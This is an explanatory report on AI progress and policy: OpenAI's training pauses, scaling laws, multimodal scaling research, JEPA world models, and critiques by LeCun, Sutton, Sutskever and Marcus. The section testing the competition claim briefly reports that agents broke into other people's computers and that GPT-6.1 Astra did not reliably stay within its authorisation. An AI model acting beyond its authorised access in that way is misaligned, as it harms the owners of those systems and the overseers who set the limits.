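It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November as planned. The presidents discussed its subject, and the Chinese account of their meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither that account nor Bessent's remarks afterwards described a separate session. On the day of the summit, Veja reported that the two governments still had to settle how the incident channel would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

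Britain takes over the G20 presidency at the same summit, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the role to negotiate a pact on common AI standards. The Greek news site Enikos, citing a Politico analysis, reports that he hopes to conclude the pact in Manchester in November 2027 and will probably begin with private talks. He would need support from both the United States and China.

### How far this tests the competition claim

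OpenAI's pauses disprove the strongest version of the competition claim, that no company can stop while others continue. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models twice while Anthropic was close behind or ahead, and gave up a planned release. Anthropic also paused some work, six months after dropping its promise to pause.

Competition may leave companies room for restraint only when restraint also serves their own interests. A carmaker in a competitive market will still recall a car with faulty brakes, because lawsuits and lost customers would cost more than the recall. An AI company whose agents break into other people's computers has similar reasons to stop and fix them. OpenAI's complaint that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorisation describes a fault that business customers would mind too. Pacing would require more of companies, because they would have to slow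 down before anything had gone wrong, for the sake of people who are not their customers.

The pauses are an even weaker test of competition between countries. OpenAI's two pauses totaled about 25 days, and the best American models lead the best Chinese ones by about seven months, so China would not have overtaken the United States even if every American company had stopped for those 25 days. American officials therefore never had to choose between pausing and keeping the lead, the choice on which Hinton's forecast depends. No Chinese company is known to have paused in response, so there is no evidence here that American restraint encourages Chinese restraint, but such short pauses gave China little to respond to.

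The effect on the overall pace of AI progress is probably too small to measure. If a company's models normally gain 10 points a year on some test, stopping all progress for 25 days would leave them about 0.7 points behind, a gap that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between models. OpenAI probably lost less than that, because its August pause covered only part of its training and its researchers could keep planning later runs.

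A pause at one company might not slow the frontier. If Anthropic or Google was going to produce the next leading model anyway, a delay at OpenAI would change which company led, or by how much, but not the world's best score.

Other things changed in the same months, including, if Amodei is right, how much AI speeds up its own development. If the pauses delayed the industry by two weeks and better research tools saved it a month, progress would appear to have sped up by two weeks, and the pauses would seem to have had no effect. Any effect may also take time to appear, since work a company postponed in September might have gone into a model it releases in 2027.

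The companies' own schedules would be better evidence than test scores, because comparing the planned and actual dates of each training run would show how long a pause had delayed it. Outsiders do not have those schedules, but evaluators working inside the companies could ask for them.

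## The case for scaling large multimodal models

Supporters of scaling argue that large neural networks improve predictably with more data and computation, and that they can learn things from pictures, sound and video that they learn poorly from text. If the supporters are right, spending on computers by rival countries and companies will keep producing progress.

### Why predicting words might require understanding

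Hinton argues that a network can't predict text well without understanding it. In his interview with Sana, he pointed out that when an answer follows a question, the network has to predict the answer's first word, which it can't do reliably without working out what the question means. Older autocomplete programs stored how often each word followed a given pair of words and ignored everything before that pair.

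He also argues that a network has to find what different facts have in common, because it has too few weights to store every fact separately. As an example, he describes asking GPT-4, before it had access to the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. GPT-4 answered that the energies and timescales are very different but both involve a chain reaction. The hotter a compost heap gets, the faster it generates heat, and the more neutrons a bomb produces, the faster it produces them. Hinton told Valence that the model had probably picked up the similarity during training, since facts with the same structure can share weights. He expects models to have found many analogies that nobody has noticed, because no one person has read about everything. Lichtenberg reports a possible example from May 2026, when an AI system proved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's theorems using a branch of mathematics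 that nobody had thought to apply.

This argument shows that understanding would help a network predict, but not that training will produce that understanding. There are about 8 quadrillion pairs of eight-digit numbers, too many for any training data to list, so a network can predict all their products only if it has learned a method of multiplying. But it can reduce its error a lot by getting the first and last few digits right and guessing the rest, and training may never take it further. Researchers can find out how far a particular network has got only by experiment.

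Hinton also thinks a network can become better than the data it learns from. He once trained one to recognise handwritten digits after deliberately mislabelling half of the training examples, and its error rate was 5 percent or less. If the wrong labels were spread evenly, half the pictures of a 3 were labelled "3" and the rest were split among the nine other digits, so the right label was still nine times as common as any wrong one. But if every mislabelled 3 had been labelled "8", the network could not have learned which label was right. By the same reasoning, a language model may learn the right answer despite scattered mistakes in its training data, but not despite a misconception that most writers share.

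### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton believed for 50 years that neural networks would work better if they were more like the brain. He changed his mind in early 2023, while looking for a way to run language models on analog hardware that would use 30 watts instead of megawatts. He realised that digital networks can share knowledge in a way that brains can't, as he explained in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024).

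A company can train many identical copies of a network at once, each on a different part of the data. Each copy computes a change to every weight, and the training program applies the average change to every copy. Suppose a weight is 0.500, and one copy computes an increase of 0.020 while another computes a decrease of 0.010. The weight becomes 0.505 in both copies, so each has learned from data that only the other trained on. People can't average their connections, so they have to exchange sentences, which is far slower. Hinton asked Valence's audience to imagine a thousand people taking a thousand different courses, after which everyone knows what all the others learned.

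Hinton uses this to explain why GPT-4 contains thousands of times more knowledge than any one person, even though a brain has about 100 trillion connections, roughly a hundred times as many as a large language model. It explains how a model can hold so much knowledge but not how well it learns from each example, and Hinton thinks people still learn better from limited data. Any large digital network also has this advantage, including the kinds that critics of today's models want to build. The argument therefore supports expecting digital systems to overtake brains, but is only a weak reason to prefer multimodal models to other digital systems.

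### What images, video and action add

Hinton's case for multimodal training is mostly about space and objects. He told Sana that some spatial facts are hard to learn from language alone, and that a model will understand objects much better if it can see them, pick them up and turn them over. In his view, such models also "need less language", and they can train on the huge amount of video on YouTube by predicting the next frame. He thinks people may well learn in much the same way, by predicting what they will see and hear next.

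One reason to train models on more than text is that writers leave out what every reader already knows. Few texts mention that a cup is still there when someone puts a box in front of it, but videos show this kind of thing constantly. A model that can also handle objects can test its guesses. If it predicts that a mug's handle is on the far side, it can turn the mug to check.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, makes a similar argument about video. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, he said that a system that can generate 10 or 20 seconds of a realistic scene has a sort of model of the physical world, because it has to get the behaviour of liquids and solid objects roughly right. He considers such a world model essential for AGI, since a robot could use it to imagine the results of several actions before choosing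 one. This is why Google made Gemini multimodal from the beginning. He admits that the videos look right to the human eye but aren't fully accurate physically, and a robot that relied on them could make mistakes because of errors no viewer would notice.

Hinton claims that multimodal training makes it easier for a model to learn about space. But he told Sana that a very good model could learn from language alone, and that GPT-4 could solve some spatial problems even before it was multimodal. His claim about action had little evidence behind it at the time. In May 2024 he said that physical manipulation was what AI was worst at compared with people.

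### The scaling law

The best evidence that more data and computation improve a model comes from scaling laws. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

*L* is the model's average error when it predicts the next token of text it has not seen. *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants the researchers estimated from their experiments.

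- *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would often be unsure of the next word.
- A/N^a is the extra error that comes from having a limited number of weights. It shrinks as the model grows, and *a* determines how quickly.
- B/D^b is the extra error that comes from having limited data. It shrinks as the training data grow, and *b* determines how quickly.

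Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from a chart in the original paper, refitted the formula, and found that the published constants fitted the data poorly. The original paper's margins of error were also far too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and the researchers had probably done fewer than 500.

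| | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula gives

L = 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08 ≈ 1.97

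where the parts are rounded. The original constants give 1.94, which is nearly the same, but they divide it up differently. They put Chinchilla 0.25 above the lowest possible error, and the corrected constants put it only 0.16 above. The correction also makes *a* and *b* almost equal, so a developer with more computation should increase weights and data in about the same proportion. Chinchilla bore this out by outperforming Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used about as much training compute but had four times as many weights and much less data.

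Doubling *N* reduces the second term by about 21 percent, and doubling *D* reduces the third by about 22 percent. Each further reduction in error therefore requires a larger increase in *N* or *D* than the last, but under the formula the error can keep falling toward *E*. Supporters find this encouraging because they can predict the gain from a larger model before paying for it. The prediction is reliable only if the curve continues beyond the sizes researchers have tested.

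The formula predicts a model's error, not its abilities. An error of 1.97 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14 percent, and at the lowest possible error it would give about 16 percent. Those two probabilities don't show what the better model can do that the other can't. A small improvement might matter very little or a great deal. For example, a model that gets each step of a problem right 90 percent of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 12 percent of the time, but raising its accuracy to 98 percent per step increases that to 67 percent.

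### Whether different kinds of data help each other

The formula describes models that learn from text. Adding images or sound could help a model by giving it more evidence about the same things, or hurt it because the same limited set of weights must fit different kinds of data.

In an early study of training on mixed data, *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran more than 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech, computer code and descriptions of molecules. Their models had between 8 million and 30 billion weights. They describe the error of a model trained on two kinds of data as the average error of two separate models, each trained on one kind, minus a constant for how much the two kinds help each other, plus terms for competition between them that shrink as the model and its data grow.

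In an invented example, two separate models have an average error of 2.50, and the help is worth 0.10. If competition adds 0.30 in a small joint model, its error is 2.70, which is worse than the separate models. If competition adds only 0.05 in a large joint model, its error is 2.45, which is better. An experiment with small models could therefore wrongly suggest that mixing data is a mistake. The formula assumes that competition fades with size, so the researchers tested that assumption by training a model with 30 billion weights on speech and text. It clearly outperformed comparable models trained on speech or text alone.

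*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of combining text and images, early fusion (one shared network) and late fusion (which first processes images in a separate network). The researchers trained 457 models, most with between 300 million and 4 billion weights. They found no inherent advantage to late fusion, while early fusion did better in smaller models and was more efficient to train. Error fell as computation increased, in much the same way as in text-only models.

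They also tried dividing the models into "experts", groups of weights that the network uses only for some tokens. This improved results considerably, and the experts tended to specialise in either text or images. The best models shared only some of their weights, which complicates the argument that a shared network needs to learn each concept only once. *Beyond Language Modeling* also found experts useful, partly because vision needs far more data than language as models grow. It reports that visual and language data complement each other, which is a reason to train on both but not a reason to share every weight.

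*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) presents evidence that training on video teaches general skills. The researchers gave the video generator Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, then judged whether the resulting video carried out the task. They generated 18,384 videos, covering 62 kinds of task in a broad survey and seven in more detailed tests. Without special training for these tasks, Veo 3 could often outline objects, remove blur, show how a tool would be used, and move a marker through a maze.

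Given ten attempts at each small maze, Veo 3 solved 78 percent of them at least once, compared with 14 percent for the previous version, Veo 2. This is a big improvement, but ten attempts is generous. A model with only a 14 percent chance of solving a maze on each attempt would reach 78 percent over ten. Veo also uses a language model to rewrite instructions, and that model could have done some of the reasoning. The researchers checked this by giving the pictures to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which couldn't reliably solve the mazes or some of the other main tasks by itself.

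It is much less clear that visual training makes a model better at reasoning in words. To find out, researchers could train two networks on the same text, add video to one network's training and more text to the other's, and then test both on problems without pictures. Without the extra text, the network with video might do better simply because it had more training. Shukor and colleagues compare multimodal designs with one another, and Wiedemer and colleagues test visual tasks, so neither study answers the question. The speech result comes closer to answering it, but speech is already language in another form. Hinton's remark about GPT-4 also suggests caution, because if a model can learn a lot about space from text, video has less to add.

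### What Amodei and Hassabis think is missing

Amodei is perhaps more confident in scaling than any other head of a major AI company. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, called "The Big Blob of Compute". He thinks clever new methods matter very little compared with the amount of computation, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a goal that a model can keep improving at as it grows. The other two items on his list concern keeping the calculations numerically stable.

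Amodei's main evidence is what happened when OpenAI, where he then worked, broadened its training data. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and didn't do well on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and began to do things nobody had trained it for. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it could continue the pattern, though not very well. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as companies move from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks.

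Patel objected that a system with a human ability to learn wouldn't need special training to use Excel or a web browser. Amodei replied that training on many tasks is meant to produce general skill, not to cover every task. But he acknowledged that it is a puzzle why models need trillions of words when people need far fewer. His tentative explanation is that people inherit a brain already shaped by evolution, while a network starts with random weights, so its training must also supply some of what evolution gave people. This makes the comparison with people less damaging, but it doesn't explain how people learn so much from so little data, and Amodei says he doesn't know the full answer.

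Amodei thinks existing methods "may just be enough". The most likely addition is continual learning, or learning from experience after release. Patel gave the example of a human video editor, who understands Patel's audience and tastes much better after six months. Amodei thinks a model can do some of this by reading, since it can take in a million tokens at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read. He sees longer inputs as an engineering problem, and in February he said there was a good chance that continual learning would be solved within a year or two.

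Hassabis is more doubtful that scaling will be enough. He told Kantrowitz that AGI will probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. But he is sure that large foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies such as Google train, will be at least a key component of AGI. He considers it undecided whether AGI will need anything besides them. He is open to hybrid systems, and he mentioned AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which combined neural networks with search through possible moves.

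In February, Demis Hassabis complained that models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world", according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). He also called their intelligence jagged, because a model that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can still get elementary mathematics wrong. In August he stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* describes him as more optimistic about timing since then, but lists continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning among the problems he said in April were still unsolved.

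Both men have a commercial interest in large models. Hassabis's list of what is missing is more persuasive than either man's optimism because it counts against the products his own company sells.

### Why reinforcement learning and longer reasoning count as scaling

Supporters see reinforcement learning and long reasoning as part of the original approach, though someone could object that these are departures from it and that today's models succeed because of them. Supporters reason that the network is the same and learns in the same basic way, with only the source of the correction changing. In pretraining, that source is the next token in the data, and in reinforcement learning, it is whether an attempt succeeded.

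The results also seem to improve in the same way. Amodei told Patel that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds roughly the same number of points to scores on mathematics contests. He said Anthropic sees this pattern on a wide variety of tasks. Patel pointed out that no one has published a scaling law for reinforcement learning comparable to those for pretraining, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

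Longer reasoning lets a model use more computation on a hard question. A transformer does about the same amount of calculation for each token it produces, however difficult the question. If it has to give the product of 27, 43 and 19 immediately, it can do very little calculation before answering. If it first writes that 27 × 43 is 1,161, it can use that result to get the answer, 22,059. The model still predicts one token at a time, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write down steps that help.

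Hinton thinks reasoning could also supply new training data. AlphaGo had a network that estimated at a glance how good a position was. Searching through possible moves gave the program a more accurate estimate, which it could then train the network to match. Hinton told Sana that language models similarly need to use reasoning to correct their intuitions. Lichtenberg reports that at the 2026 Sana summit, Hinton described a model that reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another. The contradiction is a sign that something needs to change, so models could get "hugely smarter without a lot more data".

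A contradiction between two beliefs doesn't show which one is wrong. In Go, the result of the game eventually does, and in mathematics a program can check a proof. But on a question of history or politics, a model could make its beliefs consistent by abandoning the true one. Amodei told Patel that he was still slightly unsure about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, although he already sees skills carrying over to such tasks from ones that can be checked.

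Hinton has also defended models' current ability to reason. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers, reported that reasoning models broke down when puzzles got hard enough. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton answered that a person who solves easy problems, struggles with harder ones and gives up on the hardest isn't incapable of reasoning, just not very good at it. This is a fair reply to the claim that models can't reason at all, but it doesn't show whether larger models will solve the harder puzzles.

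### What would prove the supporters wrong

If every successful addition counts as scaling, it is hard to see how scaling could fail. Its supporters once emphasised pretraining, then added reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and might also include continual learning if someone develops it.

Amodei can answer part of this objection. By his own account, his 2017 list already included the goals used in reinforcement learning, so he didn't add them later to rescue the hypothesis. The hypothesis is also testable, because a new method that produced a far better model with the same data and computation would disprove Amodei's claim that cleverness matters very little. Hinton's version is more flexible, since he gives some of the credit to new ideas such as the transformer.

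The claim can also be precise enough to test if supporters say in advance what has to stay the same. A reasonable definition of the approach is a large network that learns nearly all its skills from data or practice, using general methods that improve with more computation. Several results would then count against it:

- Models keep improving at tasks that a program can check, but the improvement doesn't carry over to other work. Amodei himself describes this as the way he could turn out to be wrong.
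- Scores stop rising with further reinforcement learning while the tests still have room for improvement.
- Engineers have to build a separate component by hand for each important skill.
- Continual learning turns out to need a network of a very different kind, which would support Hassabis's view that large models are only one component.

That last result would be the hardest to interpret. If a new network learned continually but still depended on large amounts of data and computation, Amodei could call it scaling while a critic called it a new approach. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) treats scaling models and data as one route from AGI to superintelligence and technological paradigm shifts as another, so at least some researchers at DeepMind distinguish the two.

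Hinton's advice to go "pretty much all in" is easier to test than any claim about what will eventually be enough. It would be wrong if another approach produced more progress for the same money and research time. But companies have spent far more on large models than on any alternative, so another approach could look worse today simply because few people have tried to scale it.

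## The case that a different approach is needed

Five well-known researchers argue that large multimodal models have flaws that more data and computation will not fix. Yann LeCun thinks they learn to predict the wrong things, and Richard Sutton thinks they have no goals and stop learning too soon. Ilya Sutskever says they generalise much worse than people, Gary Marcus says they can't follow rules reliably, and François Chollet says they have many skills but little ability to acquire new ones. If any of them is right, rival countries could keep buying computers and still see progress slow, unless they spent some of the money on another approach.

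### LeCun's objection to predicting tokens and pixels

LeCun has called the idea that large language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and spent 12 years at Meta, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He left in late 2025 to build world models, which are learned models of how an environment changes. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion (Brown University, 2026).

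LeCun accepts that these models are useful. At a Paris conference in July 2026, he said that they can pass the bar exam and write code but are "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video and industrial sensor readings, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). This understates what current multimodal models can do, since they take in video. He also argued that a four-year-old has seen more of the world than a chatbot has read about, but that is a reason to train on video, which Hinton also recommends. The disagreement is about what a network should learn to predict from video.

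A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because there are only about 100,000, but a video has too many possible next frames for any network to list. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), depending on which way a leaf blows. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict grey (0.5), because that gives an error of 0.25, while guessing black or white gives 0.5 on average. When many pixels are uncertain in this way, the predicted frame is a blur that never occurs in reality.

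Most current video generators avoid the blur by producing one plausible frame instead of an average. They still have to draw every leaf, though, which LeCun considers wasted effort if a robot only needs to know where the path goes. The headline of Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026) summarises his view that predicting pixels is a false problem.

### How JEPA works

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the missing part of a scene instead of its pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version that Meta trained on video while LeCun was there:

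1. The training program cuts a clip into patches and hides some of them. An encoder network turns the visible patches into vectors.
2. A second encoder turns the whole clip into vectors, including the hidden patches. Its weights are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's.
3. A predictor network receives the vectors of the visible patches and the positions of the hidden ones, and predicts the hidden patches' vectors.
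4. The error is the difference between the predicted vectors and those from the second encoder. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

The vectors don't have to contain every detail of the picture. If the visible part of a scene doesn't help predict the position of a blade of grass, including that position in the vectors only adds error, so training tends to remove it. The vectors can still include the path of a thrown ball, because that path is predictable.

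With this method, both encoders could give every clip the same vector. The predictor would then never be wrong, but the vectors would be useless. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA 2 avoids it by updating the second encoder slowly and never adjusting it directly to reduce the error. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method that adds a penalty when the spread of the vectors departs from a bell curve in any direction.

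To plan, the system must also predict what its actions will do. Researchers use recordings of a robot to train a predictor that takes the current vector and an action and predicts the next vector. They then give the system a picture of the goal, which the encoder also turns into a vector. Suppose the present scene has the vector (2, 1) and the goal has (5, 1). If the predictor outputs (3, 1) for "move right" and (2, 2) for "move up", moving right leaves a total difference of 2 from the goal and moving up leaves 4, so the system moves right.

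Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, and the planner compares whole sequences of actions. It tries hundreds of random sequences, keeps the best, tries variations on those, and repeats. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

### What JEPA has achieved

Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and then trained its action predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Meta tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in those recordings. The model picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 percent. Octo, a model trained to imitate robot demonstrations, succeeded in 15 percent of trials with the cup and 10 percent with the box.

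These are good results for so little robot data, but each is based on only 20 trials, so the true success rate with the cup could plausibly be between about 58 and 92 percent. The researchers also did much of the long-range planning themselves by giving the system pictures of two intermediate stages (the robot holding the object and the object near its destination). They also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

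Assran and colleagues also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that they adapted for planning. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, even though it considered ten times as many possibilities. A pick-and-place task takes 18 actions, so planning would take about 72 minutes with Cosmos and five with V-JEPA 2. Cosmos never completed the task. This supports LeCun's claim that drawing every pixel is wasteful. But the researchers believed theirs was the first reported use of Cosmos to control a robot, so a better adaptation might narrow the gap.

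JEPA systems came to need less computing power in 2026. LeWorldModel has only 15 million weights and can be trained on a single graphics chip in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than a rival that uses a large pretrained vision network, with similar success rates overall. To test whether it had learned any physics, Maes and colleagues measured how far its predictions were from what happened next. The error rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place, but much less when an object changed colour. However, LeWorldModel can plan only a short way ahead.

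In October, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) addressed that limit by stacking several JEPAs, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below. The top level makes a rough plan, and its predictions become goals for the level below, and so on down to the bottom level, which chooses the actual movements. When a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze, its success rate rose from 18 percent with one level to 73 percent with three, and planning took less computation. The higher levels kept track of the robot's position but lost the details of its legs, as LeCun's theory predicts.

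A fourth level reduced success to 63 percent, and on a block-pushing task even a third level made results worse, probably because the training recordings were too short. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on recordings of real robots but did not use it to control one. Planning still involves a lot of trial and error. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), the standard method starts with 25 to 800 action sequences at each level and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds.

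JEPA has beaten some alternatives at moving objects and finding routes, but nobody has shown that it can do the broad intellectual work that large models do. In September 2026, AMI was still researching and building and had announced no products or timetable, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

JEPA's summaries are also hard for people to check. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) points out that JEPA produces no readable picture of its predictions. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) reports that PAN 2, a world model released in Abu Dhabi in November, predicts changes in an internal summary and then reconstructs the video, so people can compare its predictions with what happens. Reconstructing the video takes more computation but makes mistakes easier to find.

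### Do small errors add up?

LeCun also has a mathematical argument against models that produce one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is 1 percent, that is about 37 percent after 100 tokens and 0.004 percent after 1,000. LeCun says training can make *e* smaller but cannot eliminate the problem, in his own statement of the argument, reposted as *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*. One of his slides for a New York University seminar reads "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land.

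The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies two assumptions behind it: that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

Errors are also unevenly spread. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key tokens account for most of the risk, while grammar and context make the rest nearly certain. If only 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are risky, each with a 1 percent error rate, the answer is correct about 82 percent of the time. The problem is then much smaller, but it remains because longer answers usually contain more key tokens.

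Recovery makes a bigger difference. Suppose a model that has gone wrong has a probability *r* of noticing and repairing the mistake at each later token. The probability that it is on the right track after *n* tokens is

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

If *r* is zero, this is LeCun's formula. If *r* is above zero, the second part shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer, but the first part doesn't change. With an error rate of 1 percent and a repair rate of 20 percent, the model is on the right track about 95 percent of the time, whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or a million. With a repair rate of 0.1 percent, it is on the right track only 9 percent of the time.

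The argument therefore depends on how well models find their own mistakes, and the evidence is mixed. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes models that reliably fix an error when told it came from someone else but miss the same error in their own output. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder for them to correct.

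Outside checks help more. A programming model can run its code and read the error message, and a proof checker can reject a faulty step. A simple remedy for the blind spot may be to give the model's answer to a fresh copy of the model as if someone else had written it. LeCun's argument is therefore strongest for long tasks that give no feedback until the end, such as writing a ten-year business plan.

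His own systems have the same problem. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that V-JEPA 2's predictions get worse the further ahead they go, because each prediction builds on the last. They reduce this by training the predictor partly on its own output. The robot also takes a new picture after every action and uses it to stay on course, much as a programming model uses an error message to fix its code.

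Energy-based models offer another way to avoid compounding errors. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains that such a model gives a single score to a complete answer instead of committing to one token at a time. But turning those scores into probabilities requires a sum over every possible answer. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, far too many to add up.

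When an interviewer told Hinton in 2025 that LeCun thought AI had no world model, learned mostly from text and couldn't plan, Hinton replied that "it's improving on all those fronts", according to Digital Watch. He has been right so far, but improvement doesn't show how far the method can go. LeCun repeated his view in September 2026 at Sciences Po in Paris, where he said in French that language models are "not a viable path" to intelligence like ours, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026).

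### Sutton: no goals, and no learning on the job

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that a language model learns what a person would say, but an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen. An agent that predicts a door will open can learn from its error when the door stays shut. A language model that wrongly predicts how a customer will respond does not change its weights when the customer answers.

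Sutton also thinks intelligence requires a goal, because without one no action is better than another. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, since the prediction doesn't affect the world the model is predicting. He would instead build an agent that receives a continuous stream of sensations and rewards and learns from the results of its actions for as long as it runs. He points out that animals learn this way without anyone showing them the right answer.

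Patel suggested that a model trained to imitate everything people have written would be a good starting point, and that reinforcement learning could then give it goals. Sutton doubted this because of the argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which says that methods that rely on human knowledge do well at first but eventually lose to general methods that make better use of computation. Go is a good example in his favor. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and beat that version 100 games to nil.

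Go has exact rules, a clear winner and games that take almost no resources to play, so a program can begin with random moves and lose millions of times. An agent that began with random actions in a hospital or a company would be dangerous, and useless for years. Imitation gets a model past that stage. Sutton could be right that imitation later holds the model back, but AlphaGo Zero doesn't show that this would happen outside games.

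Sutton's objection that models stop learning is harder to answer. Amodei and Hassabis, who build these models, partly share it, since both list continual learning among the things current models may still need.

### Sutskever: poor generalisation

Sutskever is the most surprising critic, because he spent years telling Hinton that a bigger network would work better. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. He did not believe a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

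His main evidence is the gap between models' test scores and their usefulness. He says a model can do very well on hard programming tests, yet when a user asks it to fix a bug, it may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks models are like the first, but more extreme. He also suspects that companies design their reinforcement learning tasks with the tests in mind, which would raise scores without making models much better at other work.

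Sutskever accepts Amodei's point about evolution for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and evolution can't have prepared them for programming. He concludes that people have a better way of learning. This is a good reply, though evolution may have supplied general abilities that programming draws on, such as planning and using language.

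Sutskever has not published his alternative, so outsiders can't judge it. He did tell Patel that a better value function might help. A value function is the part of a learning system that estimates how well a task is going before it is finished. A chess player who loses a queen for nothing knows at once that something went wrong, but a model that learns only from final results has to finish the game to find out. Sutskever compared value functions with human emotions, which let people sense early on whether they are doing well.

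Soon after the interview, he wrote online that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. A government that read this could reasonably keep building data centres.

### Marcus: rules that always work

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are bad at learning rules that apply to every input. In one early experiment he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it the odd number 1111, it produced 1110. A person would see that the rule was to copy the number, but the network had learned what to do with each digit position separately, and the last digit had always been 0.

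Modern transformers handle this example easily because they use the same weights at every position, but Marcus thinks the underlying weakness remains. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he argued that pure scaling had failed and that models still made up facts and reasoned absurdly. His evidence included Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, which used 15 times the computation of its predecessor but couldn't correctly label the parts of a bicycle. He expected longer reasoning to help mainly in mathematics and programming, where companies can produce large amounts of verified training data.

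Much of that evidence is now out of date, because the article appeared in February 2025 and companies have released several generations of models since. He also expected a major financial correction, "possibly soon". OpenAI was still raising money at a huge valuation in November 2026, so the correction has at least taken longer than he suggested, though investors can be wrong about a technology.

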